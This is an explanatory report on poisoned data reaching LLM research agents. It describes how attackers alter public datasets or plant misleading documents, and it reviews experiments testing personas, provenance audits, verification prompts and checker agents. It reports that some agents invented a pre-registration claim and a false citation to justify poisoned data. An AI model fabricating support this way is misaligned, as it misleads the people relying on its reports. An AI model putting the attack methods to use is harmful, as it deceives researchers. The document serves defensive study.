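# Defending LLM research agents against poisoned data: instructions in the prompt and safeguards outside the model

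## How poisoned data reach a research agent, and where a defence can act

A research agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools. With little human direction, it searches for documents and datasets, reads them, analyses them with code it writes, and produces a report. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are command-line agents that can work this way, and scientists increasingly use such agents to explore and analyse data. Much of the data comes from platforms such as GitHub, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, where almost anyone can publish.

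*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit that openness without interacting directly with the agent or its user. The attacker downloads a genuine dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion, and uploads the changed copy for agents to find. Poisoned data, in this sense, are documents or datasets that an attacker has altered or invented to lead whoever relies on them to the conclusion the attacker wants.

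Researchers have proposed three kinds of defence. The first instructs the agent to be careful, by giving it the character of a rigorous scientist or a checklist to work through. The second uses ordinary software to limit what untrusted data can do, however the model interprets them. The third leaves the agent unchanged and sets rules for who may publish data and what proof of origin they must provide.

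### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex. A program combines the user's request with some other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as run a command, search the web or open a file. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

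Each message in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages rank highest, followed by the developer's messages, the user's messages and the model's own replies. The system prompt sets out the model's standing instructions. Everything has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may well keep a figure but lose the name of the file it came from.

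The context window is also the agent's working memory. As *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes, an agent usually appends a record of what it did and saw at each step and removes nothing, so text it fetches early is present at every later decision. The paper measures the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material agents retrieve. In tasks four rounds long, an instruction that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 15.4% for one that arrived in the second. These figures are for commands and may not carry over to false data, but false data accumulate in the context in the same way.

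In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks a research agent whether a common sleeping pill raises the risk of hip fracture in people over seventy. In nine of the ten relevant datasets online, people who take the pill break a hip about one and a half times as often as people who do not. The tenth is a poisoned copy of one of the nine. Someone has altered the fracture records until the difference disappears, and the dataset's description calls it a corrected edition.

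The agent writes a search query, and the platform returns a list of titles and descriptions. The agent picks, say, three files based on wording, dates and perhaps download counts, before it has seen any of the data. It then downloads the files, writes code to compare fracture rates, and gets risk ratios of 1.5, 1.6 and, from the tenth dataset, 1.0. To deal with the disagreement, it might average the three, prefer the "corrected" file, or ask why a copy differs from its original. If it had picked only the tenth dataset, it would have had no disagreement to notice. Finally, it writes the report, and the doctor reads a conclusion that looks like the product of independent analysis.

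Gyevnár and colleagues track a poisoned dataset through five stages that match these steps: the agent finds it, retrieves it, uses it, derives statistics from it, and bases a conclusion on it. The dataset can drop out at any stage, often for mundane reasons. In their logs, some agents searched with a word so general that the poisoned dataset was lost among the results, and others used so many keywords that the search missed it.

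### Hidden commands and false claims

In this report, "poisoning" means that false material reaches a sound model while it is working. The word often refers instead to corrupting the data used to train a model, which is a separate problem. Two other attacks also reach a model while it is working, and they need different defences.

Prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions that the model obeys as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or other source that the model later retrieves. It works because retrieved data and instructions both reach the model as text in one context, which blurs the line between them. For example, an order in the tenth dataset's description to disregard the other nine would be prompt injection.

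The study of poisoned retrieval goes back to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that USENIX Security published in 2025. It attacks retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program compares the user's question with every text in a database and gives the k most similar to the model as material for its answer. The paper derives two conditions for a planted text. It must be among the k texts retrieved, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when the model sees that text alone. In one test, with five planted texts for each question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, the models of the time gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

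In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) named the general case an "attack by content", which supplies false or misleading information but contains no instructions. He illustrates the difference with two messages that an agent might meet while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100. One includes an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which a filter for hidden commands could detect. The other includes a claim that buyers will get 90% of the price back after three days. If the claim is true, buying there is the sensible choice. The wording is the same whether or not the seller means to pay, so the agent has to look for evidence outside the text, about the refund or the seller.

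This is why progress against prompt injection does not automatically help with poisoned data. Zou and colleagues noted that earlier studies had detected injected instructions with few errors, which made plain false text the stealthier choice for an attacker. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues likewise list indirect prompt injection and retrieval poisoning as separate classes of attack on research agents.

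The tenth dataset is an attack by content in the form of a table. Gyevnár and colleagues call such attacks "indirect data poisoning" and stress that the attacker needs neither a hidden instruction nor access to a particular database that the agent is known to consult. The boundary between content and instructions can blur, since a description that disparages a rival dataset comes close to telling the agent what to do. But the description is still a claim, and an agent that reliably refused every order in retrieved text could still believe it.

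### Four places for a defence

Published classifications of defences mostly concern prompt injection. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into three levels. Model-level defences make the model more resistant, text-level defences strengthen the prompt or monitor the text going in and out, and system-level defences treat the agent as a complete computing system and control its actions. Wen and colleagues use a similar scheme. Neither scheme covers the supply of data, and the first puts a warning written into the prompt in the same text-level class as a separate program that monitors the output. For false data, it is more useful to ask where in the doctor's case somebody could have stepped in.

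The easiest place to reach is the model's disposition. A user can add a persona to the system prompt, that is, a description of the character the model should take on, such as an honest and statistically rigorous scientist. A verification prompt instructs the model to treat retrieved claims as unproven until it has corroborated them. Neither prescribes any particular treatment of the tenth dataset. The hope is that a model so instructed will be more suspicious of the odd result. (Developers can also change a model's disposition by further training, which is not open to most users.)

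A procedure is more specific because it names the steps. One example is the provenance audit of Gyevnár and colleagues. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who published them and how they changed. The agent must look for credible papers that use the dataset, check signs of reputation such as downloads and citations, run simple statistics for anomalies, compare the dataset with others on the same topic, and consider whether someone has deliberately manipulated it. In the sleeping-pill case, the comparison is the step most likely to help, because nine datasets contradict the tenth.

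Software around the model can also enforce rules. A program might open a file for analysis only after it has found at least two other datasets on the question and computed the same ratio from each. Other designs restrict which tools the agent may use after it has read untrusted material, or keep that material out of the main model's context.

The last place a defence can act is the supply of data, before the agent starts. A data platform could moderate uploads more strictly. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest having trusted third parties certify that a dataset is real. If hospitals signed their fracture data, the tenth file would have no valid signature, and a search limited to signed data would not return it.

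### Who guarantees that the check happens?

These defences differ most in whether they depend on the model's compliance. A prompt-level defence is text given to the model, and it works only as far as the model follows it. A structural defence is a rule that software or the data supply applies regardless of what the model decides.

By this test a checklist is prompt-level, however structured it looks. Gyevnár and colleagues describe their own audit as prompt-level and consider this an advantage, because anyone can adopt it without changing the underlying system. They supplied it as a skill file. Under the Agent Skills standard, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts and reference material. The agent first loads only the skill's name and a short description. As Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* explains, the model reads the full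 file if it decides it needs the skill. So the model may never open the audit file, may open it and skip a step, or may carry out every step and discount the result. A script in the folder does not change this, because it runs only when the model calls it. A user who orders the audit in the request makes the first failure less likely, but that order is also text that the model may not follow.

Claude Code also has hooks, commands that the program runs at fixed points in its operation. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks ensure that certain actions always happen, rather than relying on the model to choose to run them. The same comparison of datasets can thus be prompt-level or structural. It is prompt-level if it is written in a skill file as a request to the model, and structural if the program guarantees it through a hook that runs the comparison and blocks the analysis until it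 is complete.

Some safeguards combine software with a model's judgement. A hook can prompt a model to assess, for example, whether a dataset looks manipulated, and Anthropic recommends this where a decision needs judgement. The software guarantees that the model is prompted, but the answer still depends on the model. Even a fully mechanical check guarantees only that it runs. A rule that rejects impossible ages will run on every file, but it will always pass the tenth dataset because all the ages in it are real.

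### What to measure

The obvious measure of a defence is how often the attack still succeeds. Gyevnár and colleagues sort runs into three outcomes. A run is a full success if the poisoned result gets through with no caveat and no detection, a partial success if the result gets through with a caveat or the agent partly detects the problem, and no success otherwise. They count a run once the false result appears in the statistics or the conclusion, so the final paragraph of a report scored as a full success is not always false.

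A wrong answer alone is also weak evidence of a successful attack, because agents make mistakes on clean data too. Puppala and colleagues therefore count a wrong answer as a security failure only if the record of the run shows that untrusted content influenced the agent's protected state or its decisions.

A low success rate can still mislead, because an agent can escape poisoning simply by never finding the bad file. The rate is a product:

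P(full success) = P(file retrieved) × P(full success, given that the agent retrieved it)

Two invented agents, each with 100 runs, show how much this can hide.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent retrieves the poisoned file | 40 | 90 |
| Runs in which the agent flags the file | 2 | 55 |
| Runs with full success | 30 | 30 |
| Full success among runs with retrieval | 75% | 33% |

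Both agents have a success rate of 30%. Agent B often retrieves the file but usually recognises it. Agent A mostly avoids the file by chance, and it loses that protection when the attacker gets the file ranked higher in search results. Gyevnár and colleagues saw this effect in their 450 runs without any defence, where longer and more critical research questions cut retrieval from 91% to 77% of runs but did not reliably change detection.

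Detection therefore needs a separate measure, the detection rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent flags the poisoned data as faulty or manipulated. Gyevnár and colleagues call it full detection when the agent recognises an attack, and partial detection when it notices that the numbers are wrong but blames a methodological or reporting error. The difference matters because the doctor may repair a file that seems to contain a coding mistake and carry on, but will throw away one that seems forged.

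The last thing to count is false alarms, because an agent that rejected every dataset would catch every altered file and still be useless. Suppose a check flags an altered file 80% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. Among the ten sleeping-pill datasets, one of which is altered, it will flag on average 0.8 altered files and 0.9 honest ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong. If only one file in a thousand is altered, it will flag on average 0.8 altered files and about 100 honest ones per thousand, so more than 99% of its warnings are wrong. Experiments that plant a poisoned file in every run miss this problem unless the researchers also count the honest datasets that the agent rejects. Gyevnár and colleagues counted them for their audit and report three, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Rejecting honest data is one way a defence can reduce utility, which is how well the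 agent still does its legitimate task with the defence in place.

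## A controlled comparison of no defence, a scientist persona and a provenance audit

Gyevnár and colleagues ran what seems to be the only published experiment that compares research agents with no defence, with a scientist persona, and with both the persona and a provenance audit. Their preprint appeared in mid-July 2026 and covers 900 runs. In 450 runs the agents had no defence, and the researchers varied the wording of the research question. In the other 450 they kept the question fixed and varied the defence.

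### Five datasets, each with two false versions

The researchers chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates in Europe, the effect of generative AI on people's motivation, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, and the safety of self-driving cars in California. For each topic, they copied real public data and altered the copy. The datasets ranged from 594 to 4.3 million rows. Every altered copy had a misleading description and, depending on the topic, invented rows, changed values or an invented companion table.

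Each topic had two false versions that pointed in opposite directions. In the genuine Philadelphia data, for example, the rate at which police stopped Black drivers stayed roughly level. In one altered copy the rate had been falling since 2018, and in the other it had been rising. Only one version was online at a time. The pairing guards against the possibility that the agents reached the attacker's conclusion because the models already leaned that way, since an existing leaning could favour only one of the two directions.

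The researchers tested Codex running GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Each agent ran in its own container with unrestricted internet access, its standard system prompt and a high reasoning setting. One author prepared the false data, and another wrote the research questions independently. None of the questions pointed to a particular dataset, so the agents had to choose their own data.

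To avoid spreading misinformation, Gyevnár and colleagues kept the false files in private repositories on GitHub, Kaggle, the Open Science Framework and Hugging Face. They gave the agents a tool that searched private and public datasets on all four platforms and labelled the private ones as public. The logs contain no sign that any agent noticed this. The agents had to try this tool before searching the wider web, which may have made them more likely to find the poisoned file. The researchers doubt it, because the searches also returned many genuine datasets and because the agents still looked for data in a few test runs without that requirement. The tool was the same in every condition, so it is unlikely to explain a difference between two defences.

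A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judge and labelled every run. It recorded whether the agent found, retrieved and used the poisoned data, whether the false result appeared in the statistics or the conclusion, and whether the agent raised a caveat or detected the problem. To check these labels, one author labelled a random tenth of each set by hand, 45 runs at a time. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

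κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the judge and human agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.80 for the undefended runs and 0.76 for the comparison of defences. If p_e were 0.5, the judge and human would have agreed on 90% and 88% of labels, respectively. That is good enough for measuring large differences between conditions, but the remaining disagreement matters for the smallest numbers in the study.

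### What the agents did without a defence

The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of undefended runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.6% of undefended runs and partially succeeded in another 9.8%. The combined rate was 58.2% when the poisoned data exaggerated the genuine finding and 60.4% when they contradicted it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.70).

Agents flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs (6.0%). They attributed it to a mistake in method or reporting in 23 of these runs and recognised deliberate manipulation in the other four.

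The attack fully succeeded least often against Codex, in 31.3% of runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. Codex also flagged the data most often, but in only 11.3% of runs, so detection can explain only a small part of its advantage. The rate of full success also varied by topic, from 35.6% on self-driving cars to 68.9% on motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that some of the questions already gave reason to doubt the sources, and that models have fewer settled beliefs about a subject as new as AI and motivation. They offered both explanations after seeing the results, and five topics are too few to distinguish between them.

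The researchers wrote three forms of each question. The shortest was one neutral sentence, and the longest asked for a critical analysis that weighed competing theories and possible sources of error. Poisoned conclusions fell from 61.3% of runs with the shortest form to 26.7% with the longest. Detection changed little and showed no reliable trend, at 3.3% with the shortest form, 8.7% with the middle one and 6.0% with the longest.

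Lower retrieval explains only about a quarter of the fall in poisoned conclusions between the shortest and longest questions, although Gyevnár and colleagues stress that much of this apparent resistance comes from agents that never downloaded the file. With the shortest question, agents retrieved the file in 136 of 150 runs (90.7%) and reached a poisoned conclusion in 92, or 68% of those retrievals. With the longest, they retrieved it in 115 runs (76.7%) and reached a poisoned conclusion in 40, or 35%. If only retrieval had changed, the longest question would have produced about 78 poisoned conclusions, so the further drop to 40 happened after agents already had the file.

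This does not show that the agents recognised the data as poisoned. According to the researchers, agents that dropped the file after retrieving it usually judged it too small or unsuited to the method the question called for, and occasionally rejected it because it had not been peer reviewed. The longer questions also set a different task. The longest one on hiring is about how researchers define fairness and how automated hiring compares with human hiring, so a table of trends in callbacks to applicants is of little use in answering it. An agent can leave a poisoned file out of such a report because the file is irrelevant.

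Giving an agent the genuine dataset as well did not reliably help either. Some agents doubted the genuine data and accepted the altered copy, because the copy's description listed supposed flaws in the original. One agent invented the claim that the poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan was published in advance. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the poisoned dataset, when the paper cited only the original. Agents also used real literature to explain surprising results that the attacker had invented. In the sleeping-pill case, the equivalent would be a report that explains at length, with references, why the "corrected" file deserves more trust than the other nine.

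### The persona and the five checks

Gyevnár and colleagues compared the defences using only the shortest question, on which the agents had done worst. They made 150 runs in each of three conditions: no defence, the persona, and the audit. They repeated the undefended runs instead of reusing the earlier ones, in case the companies had updated the models since.

The persona described a rigorous scientist in the system prompt and listed no steps. In the audit condition, the researchers kept this persona and also ordered the agent to check provenance with their skill file. The agent had to carry out five checks independently, score each one, and combine the scores into a verdict on how risky the dataset was. The checks covered publications, social markers such as stars and downloads, statistical anomalies, related datasets, and deliberate manipulation. To look for anomalies, the agent computed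 simple figures such as the range, mean and median. It compared the dataset with related ones in scale, distribution and structure.

In the sleeping-pill case, the tenth dataset would fail other checks besides the comparison with the other nine. Because it was uploaded recently, it would have few downloads and no associated papers, unless the attacker had arranged for some.

| | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
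|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full or partial success | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the data | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The attack still fully succeeded in 16.7% of runs with the persona, but in none with the audit. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for full or partial success do not overlap: 70% to 83% with no defence, 47% to 63% with the persona, and 5% to 14% with the audit.

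The audit also changed what the agents thought was wrong. With the persona, they recognised an attack in 14.0% of runs and blamed an honest error in 16.7%. With the audit, those figures were 58.7% and about 19%. The agents recognised an attack in nearly all the extra detections, perhaps because one of the five checks is about that possibility.

The defences worked about equally well for all three agents, though the agents struggled with different tasks. Claude Code's detection rate was 63.3% on motivation and 30.0% on hiring, while Codex's was 56.7% on hiring and 30.0% on traffic stops. Each rate is based on 30 runs, so these figures are rough.

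Gyevnár and colleagues report three false alarms in the audit's 150 runs, a rate of 2.0% (95% interval about 0.7% to 5.7%). The genuine datasets that were flagged did contain odd statistics, and the researchers attribute the errors to the way the agents merged the five scores into one recommendation. Agents often retrieved more than one genuine dataset in a run, so the rate per dataset is probably lower. However, a poisoned file was available in every run, so the experiment does not show how an audited agent behaves when all the data are genuine.

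### Where in the work each defence acts

Neither defence stopped the agents from finding the poisoned file. The audit took effect soon after the download, and agents went on to use the data in 40.0% of runs, 46 percentage points fewer than with no defence. Agents with the persona used the data almost as often as undefended agents, and the small difference could be due to chance. The persona took effect later, when agents drew conclusions from their results, and the falsehood reached the conclusion in only 24.0% of persona runs.

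In the sleeping-pill case, this would change the contents of the doctor's report. An audited agent would usually exclude the tenth dataset before comparing any fracture rates. An agent with only the persona would often still compute the false ratio of 1.0, print it in a table, and express caution only in the closing paragraphs. The published rates support this. Of the 150 persona runs, 83 ended in full or partial success, but only 36 had a poisoned conclusion. In about 47 runs, therefore, the analysis included the false figures but the conclusion did not follow them. A colleague who reused the table would copy the false number without the caution.

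At the conclusion stage, the persona did about as well as the longest research question had done in the undefended runs (24.0% against 26.7%). The comparison is loose because the two figures come from separate sets of runs, but it suggests that a carefully written question can keep a falsehood out of the conclusion about as well as a persona can. However, the persona also raised detection, which the longest question did not.

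### Three agents are better than one

The three agents all worked on the same topics with the same poisoned files, so Gyevnár and colleagues could also test the effect of a scientist consulting all three and distrusting the data if any one raises an alarm. This raised detection by 12.0 percentage points with no defence, 41.3 with the persona and 18.7 with the audit. The table compares the resulting rates with the rate expected from three fully independent agents, which is 1 − (1 − p)³ if each agent detects the poisoning with probability p.

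| | One agent | Any of three agents | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8.0% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Persona | 30.7% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
| Persona and audit | 77.3% | 96.0% | 98.8% |

The pooled results are close to what we would expect if the agents were independent, so whether one agent noticed the problem was almost no guide to whether another did. The researchers reached the same conclusion using Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters, which was 0.09 with no defence, −0.13 with the persona and 0.16 with the audit.

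Most of the poisoned files evidently contained something a suspicious agent could notice. With the persona, at least one of the three agents noticed it 72% of the time, but any single agent usually missed it. Three agents with only a persona did nearly as well as one agent with the audit, but required three runs instead of one. Pooling also raises the false alarm rate. If each audited agent wrongly rejected honest data in 2% of runs, independently of the others, at least one of the three would do so in about 6%.

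### How much the zero proves

The most striking result is that the audit reduced full success to zero. A count of zero in 150 runs does not mean that the true rate is zero. Gyevnár and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their percentages, and when an event never occurs in n runs, its upper limit at 95% confidence is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 150 this gives 3.84 / 153.84, or about 2.5%, so the result is compatible with one full success in every forty runs.

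The 2.5% upper limit assumes 150 independent trials, but the trials used only ten poisoned datasets, two for each topic, and each agent tried each dataset five times. If every run on a given dataset had to end the same way, the experiment would amount to ten trials, and the upper limit would be about 28%. The agents did behave differently from run to run, so the appropriate limit is somewhere between the two. But the 2.5% limit applies to further runs on the same ten files, and the uncertainty is greater for a new file made by someone else.

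The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A kappa of 0.76 means that the judge and the human disagreed on some of the 45 runs they both labelled, and only about 15 of those runs would have come from the audit condition. Mislabelling two or three runs in 150 would make little difference to the persona's 16.7%, but it could raise the audit's 0% to 2%.

The researchers count an attack as a full success only if the agent raises no caveat and detects no problem. If the agent recognises the attack, the run counts as no success, whatever figures are in the report. An audited agent has to assess each dataset's trustworthiness in writing, so it will almost always produce a caveat about a dataset that scores badly. The definition therefore partly guarantees a low rate of full success. The combined rate of full and partial success is more informative. It was 8.7%, or 13 runs in which the false result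 still reached the statistics or the conclusion with some warning attached. Whether that does harm depends on whether the reader takes the warning seriously.

None of this reverses the ranking. The audit did far better than the persona on these datasets, even at the unfavourable ends of their intervals (14% for the audit and 47% for the persona).

### Which part of the audit did the work?

The agents in the audit condition had the persona, the order to check provenance, and all five checks. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test the audit without the persona or remove the checks one at a time. Their experiment therefore measures the combined effect of adding the order and the checks to the persona, but not how much each part contributes.

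The audit could work in several ways. Comparing related datasets makes the agent collect evidence it might not have looked for, and a fixed list may keep it from stopping early. The warning that someone may have manipulated the data, which the persona lacks, could also account for most of the benefit. An extra condition combining the persona with one sentence about manipulated datasets would have been easy to run. If that condition had matched the audit, the other four checks would be largely unnecessary. If it had done no better than the persona alone, the case for a structured procedure would be much stronger.

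The researchers instead fitted a logistic regression to the scores that the agents gave on each check. This model estimates how each score relates to the chance of a "high risk" verdict and expresses the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the odds ratio is the factor by which those odds grow when a score rises by one step. The odds ratio was about 648 for the comparison with related datasets, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for publications and 30 for social markers. Taken literally, one step on the comparison with related datasets would turn a 1% chance of a high-risk verdict into an 87% chance.

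Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that inconsistency with other datasets and simple anomalies are the best predictors of a high-risk verdict. That is true of the agents' verdicts, but the same agent produced both the scores and the verdict, so the odds ratios describe how the agents weighed their own findings. They do not show whether the verdicts were correct, or how many poisoned datasets the agents would have missed without a given check.

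Odds ratios in the hundreds also tend to appear when the scores almost determine the verdict, and then their exact size means little. The regression fits this pattern, since it left almost no variation between agents or topics unexplained.

The question about deliberate manipulation did not stand out in the regression. The researchers suspect from the logs that it works indirectly, by preparing the agent to consider manipulation as a possible cause of whatever it finds in the other checks. If so, the regression would understate the question's importance, because its effect would show up in the scores for the other four checks.

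It is still quite plausible that the comparison with related datasets matters most. In the sleeping-pill case, it is the only check on the data themselves that could expose the tenth file. But this is an inference from how the check works, and nobody has yet measured what happens when an agent does without it.

### How far the results carry

The attacker in this experiment did not know about the audit. The researchers changed only the defence from the undefended runs, and nobody redesigned the poisoned datasets to pass the checks. In Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*, a Hungarian news report of July 2026, Gyevnár called the audit's reliance on signals such as GitHub stars and download counts a major limitation, because they are easy to manipulate. He also doubted that anyone could always find the misled papers afterwards, because that would require every publication to state which data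 it used and how, and many do not.

The comparison also covered only one kind of attack. Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable attacker might combine several, and there is some evidence that protection against one does not carry over to another. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports more than 11,000 runs with five agents in simulated hostile environments. Some attacks poisoned search results to plant false beliefs, and others used structural traps to drive the agent into endless loops. Agents that resisted one of these were often more vulnerable to the other. That experiment did not include a provenance audit, but the finding is relevant because an audit makes an agent visit more sources than it otherwise would.

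All five topics were social or socio-technical, and all the data were tables. The researchers think agents may be harder to mislead in medicine or the natural sciences, where models may have stronger priors about what is true. But they think false data in those fields might also be harder to detect, because even understanding the question takes expertise.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that medicine is safer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests whether an outdated document can override an answer that a model gets right unaided. Without documents, GPT-5.5, the model that ran in Codex in the audit study, answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field. Outdated documents then misled it on 74 of 83 medical items, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in coding and 2 of 15 in policy. The samples outside medicine are small. An outdated document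 also differs from a forged table because it was once correct and may come from a respectable source.

No independent team appears to have repeated the audit experiment, even though the study drew attention outside the field, including from Nature's news site, according to Qubit. Nor does anyone seem to have published a rerun on newer models. A rerun would be useful because an agent's susceptibility may change with each model, and the researchers repeated their own undefended runs out of concern about updates. Gyevnár and colleagues have released the prompts and the audit's skill file, and they provide the poisoned datasets on request, so another team could run the missing conditions without forging any data.

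## The case for instructions and checklists

In an attack by content, the poisoned text looks normal, so someone or something has to judge whether its claims are true. A language model can at least try to do this by reading a dataset's description, looking for the paper behind it, and considering whether a fracture rate is plausible for people over seventy. Software can restrict what happens to untrusted data, but a filter that looks for hidden commands does not assess whether a claim about hip fractures is true. Supporters of prompt-level defences can therefore argue that only these defences address the problem.

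Instructions are also easy to adopt. A user can add a paragraph to a request without access to the model's weights or the program around it. The same text can work for agents from different companies, and the audit by Gyevnár and colleagues worked about equally well in three such agents. When someone discovers a new kind of forgery, anyone can add a check for it the same day. Instructions might also become more useful as models improve, because a more capable model applies more knowledge and skill to each check.

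### How added text changes what an agent does

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on all the text in the context window, so an added instruction shifts the probabilities at every later step, including when the model writes search queries and tool calls.

In the sleeping-pill case, an agent instructed to corroborate surprising results might add "replication" to its search and find more of the nine genuine datasets. It might also add caveats more readily, for example by pointing out that risk ratios of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0 disagree instead of averaging them. Or it might download the original of the "corrected" file and compare the two.

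The extra step of comparing the two files is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it gives the agent new evidence that can distinguish an altered file from an unaltered one. Suspicion alone adds no evidence, so a more suspicious agent will tend to flag more unaltered files along with the altered ones.

The instruction doesn't guarantee any of these changes. Everything else in the context also influences the model, including the poisoned file's explanation of why it should be trusted. In a long session, the instruction may be only a few lines among many thousands. The model also judges whether it has complied, so an agent told to find an independent source may accept a second page that repeats the first.

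### One false document among the sources

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most detailed test of a verification prompt on research agents. Zhu, Li and colleagues built a system called MisKnow-Agent that writes misleading documents for a given research task. They were interested in false material that an agent might find on the open web, whether or not anyone had planted it there. They used written documents, whereas Gyevnár and colleagues used tables of data.

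The researchers took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark for writing long research reports. For each task, they used the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro to make up one specific false conclusion and write documents supporting it. For a task about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain, the false conclusion was that a well-known chemistry program has a new setting that solves the problem. The researchers confirmed against authoritative sources that all 100 conclusions were false.

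The documents varied in style and in apparent publisher, which ranged from a world-renowned institute to an obscure blog. Each task started with 60 documents, one for each combination of four styles and 15 institutions (five at each of three levels of authority). Of the 6,000 documents in total, 5,933 remained after filtering.

Zhu and colleagues added these documents to the material searched by two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. DeerFlow passes retrieved documents fairly directly to the component that writes the report. WebThinker splits the task into narrower questions, condenses what it reads into notes, and writes the report section by section. Each agent ran with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, so reports that only mentioned or refuted the claim did not count. DeepSeek-V4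 Pro classified the reports, and its labels matched human labels on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

No report reached the false conclusion when there were no misleading documents. When one was available, an average of 54.7% of reports did, across the six combinations of agent and model. The average was 61.0% with three misleading documents and 58.3% with five. The agents evidently accepted claims without waiting for several sources to agree.

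| What the researchers varied | Average share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the documents arrived | 40.5% in the first search, 44.2% during research, 85.5% just before writing |
| Apparent authority of the publisher | 61.0% high, 57.7% medium, 46.2% low |
| Style | 61.0% research paper, 53.0% blog, 44.0% news article, 37.5% social media post |
| Position in the search results | 66.2% top, 65.5% spread out, 64.5% bottom |

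Timing mattered most. False documents were most dangerous when they arrived just before writing, because the agent had little opportunity left to find something that contradicted them. With an earlier document, the agent may still find such evidence during the rest of the research. An instruction to check sources at the start of the work would therefore miss the most dangerous moment. Comparing documents that arrived just before writing with those in the first search is fairer than comparing them with those that arrived during research. In the first two cases, the researchers placed the documents directly in a list of results, while during research the documents appeared only if they matched a query. Wen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for hidden commands, which succeeded more often when they arrived in the first round than in the second.

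Style had a larger effect than the publisher's apparent authority, even though all the documents for a given task supported the same false conclusion. A document's position in the results hardly mattered, so moving doubtful sources down the list would do little good, at least within the ten results the agents retrieved for each query.

On average, WebThinker adopted false conclusions less often than DeerFlow (55.0% against 67.0%). The gap was widest with Intern-S1-Pro, at 21 percentage points. About 17 of those points arose because WebThinker retrieved a misleading document in only 72 of the 100 tasks, compared with 94 for DeerFlow. As with the agents that Gyevnár and colleagues tested, much of the apparent resistance came from not finding the false material. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three models on a general capability index but had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker, at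 60%.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial research agent. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its online search on. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Source authority made a much larger difference here, with adoption at 54% for high-authority sources and 8% for low-authority ones. An agent may treat files from its user differently from pages it finds itself, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

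### A verification prompt and a second agent

Zhu and colleagues then tested two defences on DeerFlow only, using up to three documents per task in the style of research papers from leading institutions.

The first was a verification prompt of about 150 words that they added to the user's question. It instructs the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to check every claim that materially affects the conclusion. The agent may state such a claim as fact only if a primary or directly relevant source supports it, or if independent reliable sources that do not seem to repeat one another do. The agent must qualify or omit weaker claims, and it must not trust a claim merely because it is well written or appears often. The prompt was the same for every task and gave no hint about which documents were false.

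The other defence was a second agent, running on the same model, that checked the finished report. It picked out the claims that mattered to the conclusion and searched for evidence on each. It kept the claims the evidence supported, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. Otherwise it left the structure of the report alone.

| Defence | Adoption with Intern-S1-Pro | Lowest adoption among the three models |
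|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60% |
| Verification prompt | 57% | 37% |
| Second agent | 58% | 20% |
| Both | 62% | 15% |

Intern-S1-Pro had the highest adoption rate in every row. The combination worked better than either defence alone for the other two models, but seemed to work worse for Intern-S1-Pro. The researchers attribute this to the second agent's searches. That agent searched the same pool as the first, so it could retrieve the false documents again and count them as support.

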